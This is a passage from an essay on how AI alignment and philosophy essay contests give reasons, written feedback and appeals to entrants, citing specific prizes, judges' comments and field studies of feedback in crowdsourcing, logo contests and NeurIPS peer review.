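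About 20 proposals did not fit any of the families. An entrant whose proposal did fit one could still wonder whether the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had noticed the feature meant to avoid the objection. ARC admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the first and second halves of the contest, and said it did not have time to correct its mistakes. A losing entrant who found an error in the reasons could publish a rebuttal, but had little hope of a prize.

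Criticising entries as a group works best when many people make the same mistake, which seems to be common. ARC found that most proposals explored approaches it had already considered. The panelist who read 170 criticisms of effective altruism also thought that most people made the same points, and complained that academics were attacking a years-old version of the movement. The panelist removed examples from the critique because they seemed mean, so it made its points without embarrassing anyone by name.

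### Signed comments from judges

AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024) gives much fuller reasons. The contest was about how AI might help people do philosophy and make wise decisions, a subject close to alignment. It drew 90 entries. Four winners shared $20,000 and ten runners-up received $500 each. Under each winning essay, one to three judges wrote comments and signed them with their initials. The organisers included criticism, partly to encourage discussion of what makes such work valuable.

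Some of the criticism was severe. Thane Ruthenis won $6,000 for an essay that tried to define philosophy and wisdom precisely. Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the judges, found it full of interesting ideas but weak in analysis and scholarship, and did not want anyone to read it without "a strong critical lens". Bradford Saad, a philosopher, thought it theorised about philosophy without showing much familiarity with the subject. Both still thought it one of the more thought-provoking entries. From these comments, a losing entrant whose work was careful but unambitious could see that these judges would forgive many gaps in an argument if the ideas were bold enough.

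Signed comments also show authors which judge made which objection. Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel's essay was about a reasoning skill that language models might need for philosophy. Nguyen enjoyed it but feared that improving this skill would advance dangerous capabilities more than the gain to philosophy could justify. David Manley, another philosopher, objected that the essay used "deduction" and "context" in two senses each, and that it had not shown philosophical reasoning to be especially deductive in either sense. Better definitions and a stronger argument might satisfy Manley but would not address Nguyen's worry. If the panel had published a joint statement calling the essay "promising, with some reservations", the authors might have fixed the definitions and believed they had answered the whole panel.

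AI Impacts showed the winners their feedback before the announcement and let them revise. Rudolf Laine, who won the top prize of $7,000, split his essay into three parts after Nguyen found that it did not hold together well. The judges had mostly commented on the original versions, so the organisers added notes where an author had since addressed a criticism. Saad recorded that he had not judged one entry because he had worked with its author on related research.

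The 76 losing entries received no individual public comments, but their authors could learn from the judges' closing remarks. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs an AI company, wanted work that improved the concepts, reasoned soundly and connected to experiments or working tools. He estimated that the essays had 1 to 1.5 of these qualities on average, and suggested taking any one of the essays and improving it where it was weak. He also noticed that the original announcement included some questions that no essay seemed to address directly, which is useful for anyone looking for a subject.

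AI Impacts published no scores. Scores would be less informative than comments, but an organiser could more easily give them for every entry. FQxI had its expert readers rate every eligible essay, so a contest run that way already has the scores. It should publish each reader's score instead of an average. An essay with a 9 and a 3 has the same average as one with two 6s, but only the first has a reader who thinks it is excellent.

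### How far the winning essays changed Open Philanthropy's views

Open Philanthropy announced the winners of its AI Worldviews Contest and their prize amounts with some general caveats, but gave no reasons for individual awards. Schukraft admitted that another panel might have chosen differently. He said the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and had found some much more compelling than others. They had sometimes liked an essay because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected. He also asked researchers not to treat the winners as a guide to the best topics to explore.

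Mowshowitz, who had helped write the one-line citations for the AI Alignment Prize, complained that these caveats left readers unable to tell which points the judges had found useful and which they had mostly rejected. He expected most of the work by entrants and judges to be wasted. A judge could have answered in two sentences the questions that he and another commenter, Daniel_Eth, had about one of the two first-prize essays. It had argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect AGI within 30 years. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal and could not see why the judges had rated the essay so highly. Daniel_Eth thought it obvious that markets did not expect AGI, and asked whether the judges had previously believed otherwise.

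Chris Leong asked how far the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, since the choice of winners made it seem less worried about AI. Another reader was upset that the funder seemed to be losing its sense of urgency at the worst possible time. Schukraft told Leong that the staff held a range of opinions, and that even for the judges he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He said it was not surprising that the winners were more sceptical of the risk, because the contest had sought the best challenges to the funder's worldview. However, an essay arguing that the risk was much higher would also have challenged that worldview.

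His answer is awkward for a contest that gave 67% of the weight to changing judges' beliefs. The judges may still have applied that criterion, because they had to rank the essays and a small change beats none. But if no essay changes the judges' beliefs much, the other 33%, for clarifying concepts, can easily decide the result. Suppose essay A gets 2 out of 10 for changing beliefs and 9 for clarifying concepts, while essay B gets 4 and 3. A's total is 0.67 × 2 + 0.33 × 9 = 4.31, and B's is 0.67 × 4 + 0.33 × 3 = 3.67. A wins even though B scored twice as high on the criterion with more weight.

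A commenter, ShayBenMoshe, asked whether any entry had informed a panelist in one of the ways listed in the announcement, and if so, how. If none had, the commenter asked, had the judges learned something they hadn't anticipated, or was the contest less useful than they had hoped? The thread shows no reply from Schukraft. Open Philanthropy could have answered without identifying its anonymous panel, for example by publishing how many panelists had changed each estimate and by how much.

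The funder did say that it considered the results of a 2022 tournament on existential risk the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The results had not been entered in the contest, but the funder gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for them. It therefore rated them above all 135 entries as a challenge to its views.

### How a reason commits the judges

Writing down a reason can make a judge more careful. For example, a judge who writes that the winner answered the main objection well may notice that a losing essay answered it better.

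Reasons can also affect later decisions. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that a stated reason commits its author in later cases, and he returned to reason-giving in *Thinking like a lawyer* (2009). A reason is usually more general than the decision it supports, so it applies to other cases too. If the AI Alignment Prize's judges had announced only that Maxwell had won $2,000, they would have committed themselves to nothing. By explaining that they liked his philosophical ideas but not his proposal, they accepted that good ideas can make up for a doubtful proposal. Someone who lost with a similar entry in the second round, which had the same rules, could fairly have asked why. The judges might have replied that the entry's ideas were less original, or that they had changed their minds, but they would have had to consider whether they were being consistent.

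Contest judges are not courts, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that people do not normally feel bound by their own past decisions unless someone has relied on them or has come to expect the same again. The judges of a one-off contest can therefore change their minds freely once it is over. This changes if the contest runs every year and entrants study the earlier results. When a losing entrant in the AI Alignment Prize asked how to improve, one commenter recommended reading the winning entries in detail. An entrant who spends months following that advice has relied on the judges' earlier choices.

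ARC's posted counterexamples were binding on later entrants. Schukraft, by contrast, warned that the winners did not represent the funder's "settled institutional tastes". This warning is honest if the next panel may want something else, but it gives future entrants less guidance.

### The case against publishing reasons

The published reasons for a decision may not be the ones the judges had. Panels often decide by adding up votes, and somebody then has to explain the result. In the 2022 criticism contest, panelists cast nearly 800 votes. One organiser wrote the announcement with help from a few others, and most of the panel did not have time to read it carefully before publication. It listed what "we" liked and disliked about each winner, but some judges may have voted for different reasons. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking judges to write a line explaining their score as they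 rate each entry, and then publishing those lines.

Sometimes the true explanation for a difference in prize money is just arithmetic. Laine received $1,000 more than Ruthenis in AI Impacts' contest because the organisers divided the money according to the judges' average views. They did this because the judges agreed more about which four essays were best than about their order. This explanation appears in a footnote, and none of the judges' comments gives one. Justifying the extra $1,000 by the merits of Laine's essay would have been less honest.

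Entrants may also write to please the judges, which is why Open Philanthropy kept its panel anonymous. The AI Impacts comments showed that Nguyen had doubts about highly conceptual work and that Saad wanted more datasets and tests. If the same judges returned, some entrants might abandon theoretical essays they were well placed to write. But some guidance is useful. Entrants who learn that a judge wants authors to answer objections will probably write better essays, though those who learn which conclusion the judge favours may simply argue for it.

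The risk of embarrassment is a stronger objection to publishing criticism of losers than of winners. Ruthenis received harsh comments along with $6,000, but a loser would receive only the comments. Organisers could ask entrants in advance whether they would accept public criticism, or send the criticism privately. Judges risk embarrassment too, since readers may find mistakes in their comments, and some will protect themselves by writing vaguely.

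It is also unclear whether giving reasons makes losers more willing to accept a result. One entrant in the criticism contest suspected that nobody had read their entry, because they had pointed out two typos on a website and someone had corrected only one. One specific sentence about the entry would have shown that someone had read it. But reasons can also create grievances. Nguyen found Gabriel Recchia's proposal for new datasets promising but not very original or detailed, and still thought it deserved a top prize, for which it received $3,000. An entrant who lost with a more original essay might resent the result more after reading that.

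### Whether to list every entry

Both organisers and readers worry about publicising weak work. Zach Stein-Perlman thought several of Open Philanthropy's winning essays were poor, and feared that people would defer to the funder and add the essays to reading lists despite its caveats. Specific criticism, such as the AI Impacts judges gave, guards against this better than a general warning because readers can see which parts to doubt.

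The AI Alignment Prize's organisers had a similar concern when they refused to list all the first-round entries. One participant replied that the organisers could list everything and still promote the winners, and that proper labels would let readers decide what to read and develop further. Another commenter preferred to keep only "the cream of the crop".

The labels were the better idea, because someone choosing at random from an unlabelled list of 40 entries with six winners would pick a losing entry 85% of the time. Labels would have solved that problem and still let readers who distrusted the judges look for good work the judges had missed. The rules already required entrants to post their work publicly, so a list would not have exposed anything private.

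Some authors may still not want a page that permanently records their work as a losing entry. ARC left the choice to entrants by encouraging them to publish their own ELK submissions rather than posting them all.

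## Written feedback to individual entrants

Published reasons often leave authors unsure whether an objection applies to their own essay. A judge can settle that by writing to the author. The author can use comments received before the deadline to revise the entry, but comments sent after a rejection can only explain the result or help with another attempt.

### Early comments and who gets them

Organisers have more to gain from commenting on proposals before entries close than after. Suppose a judge notices in October that a student's off-switch proposal would teach an AI system to switch itself off. If the judge tells the student then and entries close in December, the student has two months to fix the problem, and the judges get a better proposal to read. If the judge waits until January, the organiser gains nothing unless the student enters again or keeps working on alignment.

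Comments on early drafts favour entrants who finish early. If a good comment raises an entrant's chance of winning $5,000 from 10% to 15%, it is worth $250 on average. A full-time researcher with a draft ready in the first month can get that benefit, but someone who writes at weekends and finishes on the last day can't.

Submitting early also has a disadvantage if entries are public. A commenter on the first announcement of the AI Alignment Prize pointed out that later entrants could draw on earlier entries, so anyone who wanted to win had a reason to wait. The commenter wanted Christiano to promise extra credit to early entrants whose ideas others built on. Feedback from the judges may partly make up for this risk.

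An organiser can make early feedback fairer by commenting on every draft that arrives by a set date, or by answering in public. In the ELK contest, one participant posted two rough proposals that the Alignment Research Center thought its existing counterexamples already covered, and asked why they didn't qualify. Another reader explained the problem with the first in a public reply, which anyone else with the same idea could read. The proposal would have forced the AI system to think in human concepts. That might make its predictions less accurate, and a developer who skipped the restriction would then overtake one who applied it.

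Private comments are harder for other entrants to benefit from. Holden Karnofsky spent 10 to 15 hours on the ELK problem, during which he sent ARC some rough ideas and got feedback. He spent about as long again before producing the proposals that ARC rated at $15,000. The feedback may have helped, but he had also spent a lot of time discussing AI safety with Christiano, who ran ARC. Few newcomers could have matched that, even with the same comments on their drafts.

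### The AI Alignment Prize

In the first round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev said they might comment on early entries so authors could improve them. For the second, Mowshowitz and colleagues warned that the number of entries might limit their feedback. After only 12 people took part in the third, Mowshowitz and Slepnev said they would try to comment on every early entry in the fourth. Although this was the firmest promise of feedback, the fourth round received the fewest entries.

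Some of the advice was short and public. An organiser told Scott Garrabrant that the easiest way to improve his post was to add a simple real-world example to each section. Garrabrant later thanked readers who had supplied examples, and disclosed that he had added the outline at the top after the deadline. He won first prize. The organisers had asked John Maxwell for a frozen copy of his entry, but they did not say whether they had counted Garrabrant's outline. Organisers who invite improvements should say which version the judges will read.

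After the first round, a losing entrant asked whether everyone who had not won could have feedback before the next round. An organiser replied that this entrant had received none because the entry had arrived close to the deadline, then emailed some. Another losing entrant asked and also received an email. In the second round, someone posted an entry hoping to be "early enough this time" for comments before the deadline.

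One regular participant noticed that people were more likely to get feedback if they asked for it. Giving feedback on request saves the organisers from writing to people who don't care, but it favours entrants who feel entitled to ask. A newcomer who suspects their entry was embarrassing may need comments more but be less willing to ask for them. A box on the entry form marked "I would like comments if I lose" would make asking easier.

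Three days after naming the first-round winners, one of the organisers posted a summary of the usual feedback. Most of the feedback emails had made nearly the same point. The organiser compared alignment to building a bridge from one bank of a river. Researchers understand mathematics and computer science, which are on their own side. Desire, empathy and respect are on the far side, and nobody knows how they work, so a proposal can't use them as building materials. Training a neural network to imitate human values would not solve this, because an imitation could pass many tests and still not work for the right reasons.

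The second round had more than ten weeks left, so new entrants could check their drafts against this objection. For entrants whose proposals had this fault, the post was probably about as useful as a personal email, but it did not help those who had lost for another reason.

#### How much entrants valued comments

One entrant thanked the organisers and wrote that comments offering a different perspective "can almost be more rewarding than money". Tom Everitt, who shared first prize in the second round, considered the recognition more important than the money and invited further criticism by email.

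A reader soon posted detailed notes on the winning paper, which Everitt had written with Marcus Hutter. The notes ranged from a possible mistake in a footnote to the argument that an AI system could learn a great deal about human preferences and still go wrong in a situation that no human had described. Everitt said he would update the draft within a few weeks. Winners attract comments like these because the announcement brings them readers, but the other entrants get no such publicity, though they may need the criticism more.

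Another participant said the prize had prompted them to put real effort into alignment, but that the offer of feedback was not a strong incentive, because anything worthwhile they posted on LessWrong would get comments anyway. They guessed that the prize had motivated them by showing that serious researchers wanted contributions from amateurs.

That confidence in the forum's readers may have been too high. One reader regretted not commenting more on the entries, which were so long and serious that the reader felt obliged to set aside a block of time and think of something worth saying, instead of reading them over lunch. Established forum members can perhaps rely on others to make that effort, but an unknown author has less reason to expect it.

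### An ELK entrant's unanswered question

In January 2022 a pseudonymous entrant sent a proposal to the ELK contest. The entrant had no experience in AI safety but knew how to exploit weaknesses in complex technical systems. They wanted to find out where they would stand on alignment after 100 hours of thought, and whether to consider changing careers.

ARC replied with short comments on the part of the submission about what it had been like to work on the problem, but did not address the entrant's approach or analysis. The entrant wrote back to ask whether this meant ARC was not considering two of the ideas, and criticised another person's proposal partly to show that they had understood it, but received no answer.

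The entrant then published the submission and the follow-up message, and asked whether the work was "Not Even Wrong", meaning too confused for anyone to say which step was mistaken. They thought ARC would have pointed out an obvious error, so its silence might mean the analysis was not worth discussing. They did not accuse ARC of treating them badly, because they thought it had implicitly promised only to read the submission, which it had done. They wrote that the researchers "owe me nothing". This seems consistent with the contest's terms, in which ARC offered to tell authors whether their ideas were on track only if it had time.

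#### What silence means

One respondent thought that ARC's reply resembled what a researcher would send to someone whose work seemed intelligent but not promising, and that the entrant should read nothing into the silence afterwards. They compared the entrant to job applicants who are rejected after several rounds of interviews and decide they must have been terrible candidates. The entrant found this helpful and concluded that when there are hundreds of submissions to handle, a lack of detailed feedback is at most a weak signal.

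An unanswered email is only weak evidence that an entrant is not promising. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of entrants are promising, and that a busy organiser answers follow-up emails from 20% of the promising entrants and 10% of the others. If 100 entrants write, 16 promising ones and 72 others get no answer. The probability that an unanswered entrant is promising is therefore 16/88, or about 18%, down from 20%. Silence would be strong evidence only if the organiser answered nearly all promising entrants.

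#### What strangers' comments achieved

Two other readers criticised the analysis itself. The entrant had reduced the ELK problem to a few on-off values. One showed whether something that looked like a diamond was present, and a hidden one showed whether it was fake. The AI system could read both. The entrant argued that training data limited to what a person could see would not teach the system to report that the diamond was fake.

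One reader replied that this version was too simple to be solvable. In the original problem, researchers can hope to train the system on simple events that people understand, then find a way to make its honesty carry over to complicated ones. A version with only a couple of on-off values has no simpler cases to start from.

Another reader picked out three places where the text seemed to miss the point. For example, the entrant had begun by discussing how likely each situation was, whereas ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. The entrant agreed that some passages had gone wrong and explained what they had meant. The two then found they had agreed all along that nobody could solve the problem without relaxing some of its assumptions. The entrant had been trying to prove this, while the reader had taken it for granted and had been looking for an interesting way to relax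 those assumptions.

This criticism was much more useful than learning that the proposal had lost, because a reader who already accepts an essay's conclusion will see little in the argument for it. But the reader admitted to having no idea what ARC had thought. The entrant also had to publish everything and ask strangers to read it, and by then it was too late to win a prize. Organisers who can't comment on every entry could open a public thread where losing entrants can ask for this kind of criticism.

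### Announcing that nobody will explain

The Future Fund's entrants knew beforehand that they would get no personal explanation. Beckstead also said that the fund would not answer questions by email, though people could ask them publicly under the announcement. The fund did arrange for forum moderators to advise authors on drafts they feared might be harmful to publish, for example because they revealed how to build a dangerous AI system.

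Telling entrants in advance that they will get no comments is fairer than leaving them to find out. Suppose a newcomer values the time an essay would take at $1,200 and her chance of a prize at $1,000. She would enter if she also expected comments worth $300 to her. If the organiser says there will be none, she stays away and loses nothing. If the organiser doesn't say so and then sends none, she has given up $1,200 of her time for an average return of $1,000. An announcement also makes the lack of comments easier to interpret, because entrants know that nobody gets them, however promising or hopeless their work.

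Telling entrants in advance "We won't be able to explain" doesn't make the lack of feedback any more useful to someone who enters anyway, and it may put off the outsiders the contest is meant to attract. A funder offering $1.5 million prizes might reasonably have paid someone to write a few sentences to each serious entrant, so not doing so was partly a choice about how to spend the budget.

Organisers can also go too far in reducing their own workload. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Rules* ruled out acknowledgements and did not accept proof of sending as proof of receipt. An automatic receipt would at least have let unsuccessful entrants know that their essays had arrived.

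AI Alignment Awards had nearly the opposite problem. Its website gave a commenter who had volunteered to judge the impression of an ordinary 500-word essay contest. After an organiser clarified how the contest would work, the commenter understood that an essay would often be only a first step, leading to direct feedback and further research. The commenter advised the organisers to make the feedback much more explicit on the website, if that was how they meant to run the contest.

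### Field studies of feedback and rejection

#### Whether rejected people try again

Piezunka and Dahlander (2019), in *Idea Rejected, Tie Formed*, studied organisations that ask the public for ideas, such as suggestions for new products. Their data covered 70,159 organisations and 1,336,154 contributors. They found that newcomers were more willing to submit another idea if the organisation explicitly rejected the first one than if it ignored it. The effect was stronger if the rejection included an explanation, and stronger still if the explanation's writing style resembled the contributor's.

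According to INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the research, *In Crowdsourcing, You Have to Know How to Say “No Thanks”*, 88% of these newcomers got no response to their first idea. Even a bare rejection worked better than silence. More surprisingly, it made no difference how far the message engaged with the substance of the idea. The researchers concluded that people wanted a small sign of mutual respect, such as a formal answer to a formal proposal.

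The organisations chose whom to answer, so some of the difference may have come from who received replies rather than from the replies. A manager may be more likely to write to someone who seems keen, and keen people are more likely to return anyway. The researchers compared differently worded rejections to narrow down the causes, but they did not assign replies at random.

*Not Good Enough, but Try Again!* (Aaltonen and Wattal, 2025) provides better evidence on explanations. Aaltonen and Wattal studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask and answer questions, which changed its rejection notices in 2013 to explain more (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). They treated the change as a natural experiment, because people whose first question was rejected just before it should have been much like those rejected just after, except for the notice they received.

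The more informative notices raised the share of rejected newcomers who came back by about 21.7 percentage points. That is a large effect for a change of wording, although another change to the site at about the same time could account for part of it.

Aaltonen and Wattal found no evidence that the explanations in the notices led people to ask better questions, or more of them, though the extra people who stayed did ask more questions on average. Temple University (2025) reports that Wattal thinks employers who turn down job applicants and online shops that reject sellers' listings could learn from the study. Both suggestions are plausible, but the study did not test them.

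The study also didn't include grant applicants or paper authors, who are more like the entrants in an alignment prize. Rejection alone may push some of them to improve. Wang and colleagues (2019) compared researchers who had narrowly won a grant with others who had narrowly missed one, and found that those who missed improved more over time. This doesn't show that comments helped, and such a comparison can make rejection look better than it is if the weakest rejected applicants give up.

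#### Whether feedback improves an entry

Gross (2017), in *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development*, analysed 4,294 online contests in which a company paid a few hundred dollars for the logo it liked best. A typical contest attracted about 35 designers and about 115 designs in total. During the contest, the company could rate designs from one to five stars. Gross compared how often a designer's second design earned a higher rating than the first when the designer had seen the first rating before submitting the second, and when they had not.

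| Rating of first design | Improved without seeing the rating | Improved after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 26% | 51% |
| 2 stars | 27% | 41% |
| 3 stars | 17% | 26% |
| 4 stars | 6% | 11% |

Designers whose first ratings were low improved the most, though they also had the most room to improve, since someone with four stars could only move up to five. A one-star rating gives little detail, but it was enough for them to know to abandon their first idea and try another.

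The ratings also led some designers to quit. After the first rating, designers with high marks were 50% more likely to continue than those with low marks. In Gross's model, a designer's chance of winning is the total quality of their own designs divided by the total quality of everyone's. Suppose a designer has one design with a quality of 1, and the rivals' designs total 9. A second design of the same quality would raise the designer's chance of winning from 1/10 (10%) to 2/11 (18.2%), an increase worth about $25 if the prize is $300. If the designer learns that the rivals' total is 99, the second design raises the chance only from 1% to 2%, which is worth about $3. If the second design would take $5 worth of the designer's time, it is worth making in the first case but not in the second.

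Suppose the rating also shows the designer how to make a second design with a quality of 3. The chance rises to 4/103, or 3.9%, which is worth almost $9 more than before, so it makes sense to continue. Gross estimated which effect was stronger by simulating the contests under different rules. Rating every design reduced participation but produced 5.5 times as many top-rated designs as giving no ratings. Private ratings did better still, because designers could learn from their own ratings without seeing exactly how good their rivals were.

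Wooten and Ulrich (2017), in *Idea Generation and the Role of Feedback*, ran six week-long logo contests for consumer products on two websites. Designers in each contest received either no feedback, random feedback or accurate feedback every day, and a panel of likely customers judged the designs. Accurate feedback was associated with greater participation and higher average quality, but not with better top entries, and no feedback or random feedback may even have produced better ones. With accurate feedback, the designs also became more alike in quality as the contest went on.

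Six contests are few for comparing three treatments, so differences between the products could explain part of the disagreement. Another possible reason is who did the judging. In Gross's data, the company gave both the feedback and the later ratings, so designers could succeed by learning its taste, whereas Wooten and Ulrich had a separate panel judge the entries. An alignment prize resembles Gross's contests in this respect, and a judge who is pleased that entrants followed the advice may wrongly conclude that their ideas are now more likely to work.

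The value of feedback also depends on its timing and the number of entrants. In simulations based on other logo contests, *The Role of Feedback in Dynamic Crowdsourcing Contests* found that giving feedback only in the second half led to better results than giving it throughout. CSULB's *New Perspective* summarises a model in which the best amount of feedback rises with the reward, the length of the contest and the entrants' expertise, but falls as more people enter. Early comments would therefore suit an alignment prize with a dozen expert entrants and six months to run, but not one with hundreds of entrants and four days.

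### What carries over to alignment essays

A designer can produce another logo in an afternoon, but an alignment researcher may spend weeks on one essay and have no time to write another. A two-star rating would therefore discourage the researcher without giving much help. Useful comments have to identify the weak step in the argument, and writing them takes much longer than giving a rating.

A company that commissions a logo is a good authority on whether it likes the logo, but a judge of an alignment essay may be wrong about the essay. If judges comment on drafts, several entrants may drop an unfamiliar idea that one judge dislikes, and the contest may produce tidier essays with fewer surprising ideas. The result from the six logo contests makes this a reasonable worry but does not establish that it happens. Judges can reduce the danger by separating errors from matters of taste, because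 an author should give more weight to "this step doesn't follow" than to "I find this approach unpromising".

The findings about silence probably apply better to alignment prizes. Newcomers to alignment also have little information for deciding whether anyone wants to hear from them again. One participant in the AI Alignment Prize suggested that entries had fallen partly because newcomers saw the polished winning work and lost hope. The participant had felt this way in the second round. With a short reply, the judges could have told such people that they were closer than they thought.

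Getting people to return matters less to an essay prize than to a website that needs a steady supply of questions. If 200 people return with the same weak proposals, the judges are worse off. Falsely encouraging an entrant who has no chance of winning would also lead them to waste another month of work. Organisers may therefore want to encourage some losers more than others, and some will refuse to comment on certain entries, as Manifund did with text it considered mostly AI-written.

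### The same rejection written three ways

Suppose the judges have read the student's off-switch proposal, found a gap in the appendix meant to answer the main objection, and rejected the entry.

The organiser could send a form letter:

> Thank you for your entry. We received many strong submissions and are sorry to say that yours did not win a prize. We hope you will enter again.

The student now knows the result and can submit the proposal elsewhere. Evidence from crowdsourcing suggests that even this is better than no reply. But the same letter could go to every losing entrant, so "we hope you will enter again" doesn't help the student decide whether to.

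A reason code is almost as quick to send:

> Your entry did not win a prize. Main reason: 3 (insufficient technical detail).

This narrows things down, but the student might still have to guess whether to add equations, describe the training data or lengthen the appendix. Stack Overflow's reviewers have a similar list of reasons for rejecting edits to posts. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) points out that each of these labels can cover several problems. It quotes a contributor who disputed a rejection because they believed their formatting had improved the post. Codes work better if each one refers to a paragraph with an example of the fault.

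Three specific sentences would take a judge longer:

> Your main proposal gives the system a reason to switch itself off, and we agree that the appendix is meant to prevent this. The fix there is to pay the system whatever it would have earned if it had kept running, but you don't explain how the designers would calculate that amount. A small worked example, even with only two possible actions, would have moved the proposal up our ranking.

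The student can tell that somebody read the appendix, and can spend the next month on the calculation instead of rewriting the introduction. If page 9 already explains how to work out the payment, the student can point to that page in reply.

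## Independent judges, appeals and legal remedies

Even if a student can show that page 9 of their entry answers the judges' objection, someone has to review the reply. The judge who missed the page would have to admit a mistake to accept it, and an outsider might not know enough about training AI systems to tell whether the answer on page 9 is right.

### Funders who judge their own contests

Open Philanthropy chose its judges from its employees and contractors. David Thorstad, who had objected to its criteria, also asked it to add outsiders. He thought its staff, like effective altruists generally, had strong and unusual views about AI, and that a panel closer to the field as a whole would make the result more credible.

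Schukraft replied that Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges and decided against them. It wanted the essays to change its own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent its point of view. He shared Thorstad's worry about groupthink but hoped to address it through a separate project, in which people who disagreed about AI risk argued directly and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement.

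The argument for a broader panel drew on research into how groups reason. Many social scientists think that like-minded groups drift towards groupthink and extreme positions, especially if the members selected themselves and argue mostly online. If so, a contest judged by insiders will tend to confirm what they already believed. Another part of the argument was that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally give its own people one or two seats at most and fill the rest with established researchers and people from industry. It would also allow at least six months for entries and hide the authors' names from the judges.

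Defenders of the staff panel answered that an outsider might reward an essay that the funder found useless. One imagined an essay winning because it appealed to a social conservative on the panel. Another said that almost no organisation would let an outside board decide whether to drop one of its main programmes, and that if the funder was going to weigh the board's arguments itself, it might as well read the essays.

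These are good reasons not to hand the whole decision to outsiders, but they don't rule out including one or two outside judges. A staff member knows whether an essay changed her mind, but she can be wrong about whether it should have. An outside judge could point out what she had misunderstood and still leave the award to her. Such a check was more useful under Open Philanthropy's rules, which allowed a single judge to pick all six winners from the finalists and guaranteed blind grading only at the screening stage.

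Organisers have been stricter about entrants with connections to the contest. Open Philanthropy barred its own employees and agents, their close relatives and anyone living with them from its contest, and the Alignment Research Center paid nothing to its board member Holden Karnofsky. Such rules stop a funder from paying its own people, but they don't cover a judge who is an entrant's friend, former supervisor or rival, which is more likely in a field this small.

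### An author on the jury

In August 2026 the EA Forum held a contest for critiques of an argument by Anthony DiGiovanni. He argues that we know so little about the long-run effects of our actions that impartial altruism gives us no reason to prefer one action to another. This is a question in philosophy rather than AI alignment, but it is just as hard to settle. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges. Another, Jesse Clifton, had worked with him on related research. The third, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, had played no part in the work.

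In the comments under *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition*, a reader asked whether it was strange for an author and his collaborator to judge criticism of the author's work. An organiser agreed that it was not ideal, but said that other experts had not been available and that the three judges had the knowledge and were willing to put in the time. The organiser hoped that the independence of the third judge, Mogensen, would partly address the concern.

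Another reader, who works in philosophy, could not imagine a society of logical positivists giving W. V. O. Quine a prize for the essay that did much to undermine logical positivism. The organiser said such critiques were welcome if they addressed one of the argument's premises, defended a counterargument or proposed a constructive way out.

The contest drew 76 essays. Aldred (2026), in *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, reported a first prize of $2,500 and joint second prizes of $1,500 each. The judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. A biased jury would have withheld it, but so would a fair jury if no essay had refuted the argument.

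The judges' published comments are more informative. They explain in detail where each winning essay fell short, and in one a judge reports changing their view on a technical point in the author's favour. That makes it less likely that the judges were simply being defensive, though it was a much smaller concession than one that would have cost $50,000. The organisers could have let Mogensen decide the large prize and asked DiGiovanni only to write a reply for him to consider.

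Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, had entered under a pseudonym. He had dealt with all three judges before and thought blind review would be fairer. Aldred called this a great point and admitted not having thought of it when designing the competition. Hiding names is much easier than finding another expert, but it would not have made DiGiovanni less attached to his own argument.

### The Future Fund's second panel

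The Future Fund kept the main decision for itself but planned an outside check. Beckstead wanted entrants to trust the contest even if they doubted that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, would therefore choose the superforecasters on the second panel, who would look for entrants who had won nothing but would have won if the panel had run the contest.

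The superforecasters could add awards but not remove any. If they thought an entrant deserved one of the prizes of $500,000 to $1.5 million, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000. It would do this for at most one entrant for each of its three propositions. The fund would also pay any additional smaller prizes they recommended. Beckstead compared them to "a lay jury" and conceded that superforecasters had proved their skill only on shorter-term questions.

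This arrangement could have awarded a prize to a good essay that the fund disliked without taking money from existing winners, but it could not have corrected an undeserved prize. An author whose essay merited $1.5 million might also have received only $200,000.

Beckstead's example of how the superforecasters might decide was to ask whether an essay had changed their own estimates. A less obvious problem with this test is that they could overlook an excellent essay whose conclusion they already accepted. Suppose the fund puts the risk of catastrophe at 15%, the superforecasters put it at 2%, and an excellent essay arguing for 2% fails to persuade the fund. The essay wouldn't change the superforecasters' estimate either, because it was already 2%. To help the author, they would have to ask whether the essay should have persuaded the fund.

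One commenter proposed putting someone less worried about AI risk, perhaps a superforecaster, on the main panel. That judge could have challenged the others before they decided. Neither idea was tested, because FTX collapsed before the judging began.

### How often expert judges agree

In an appeal on merit, a new judge gives a second opinion. This is useful if competent judges usually agree, because a different opinion then suggests that the first judge made a mistake. Researchers have found low agreement among judges of machine-learning papers and, more recently, of AI safety proposals.

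NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first trial, which Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran as programme chairs in 2014 with about 170 of 1,678 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger trial from 2021, in which the two committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with 26% in 2014. Committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed about 35%.

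The 23% disagreement rate understates how much the committees differed over which papers to accept, because both rejected most of them. The first committee accepted 206 papers and the second accepted 195, with only 99 in common. If every paper rejected by the first committee had been appealed to the second, 96 would have been accepted. If the second committee had also reheard the first committee's 206 acceptances, it would have reversed 107.

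Neither committee necessarily did anything wrong. Many papers were borderline, and the disagreement falls to 16% if decisions that a committee itself marked as close calls count as agreement. But on 24 papers, both committees were unanimous and reached opposite conclusions.

Most alignment prizes are far more selective than NeurIPS, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found that decisions get more arbitrary as selection gets stricter. The two committees recommended 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, about 3% of the total, and agreed on three. Open Philanthropy gave prizes to about 4% of its entries. The comparison overstates how arbitrary prize decisions are if choosing papers to highlight is more subjective than choosing the best ones, as Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect. Even so, two equally good panels might well have chosen mostly different winners for Open Philanthropy's prizes.

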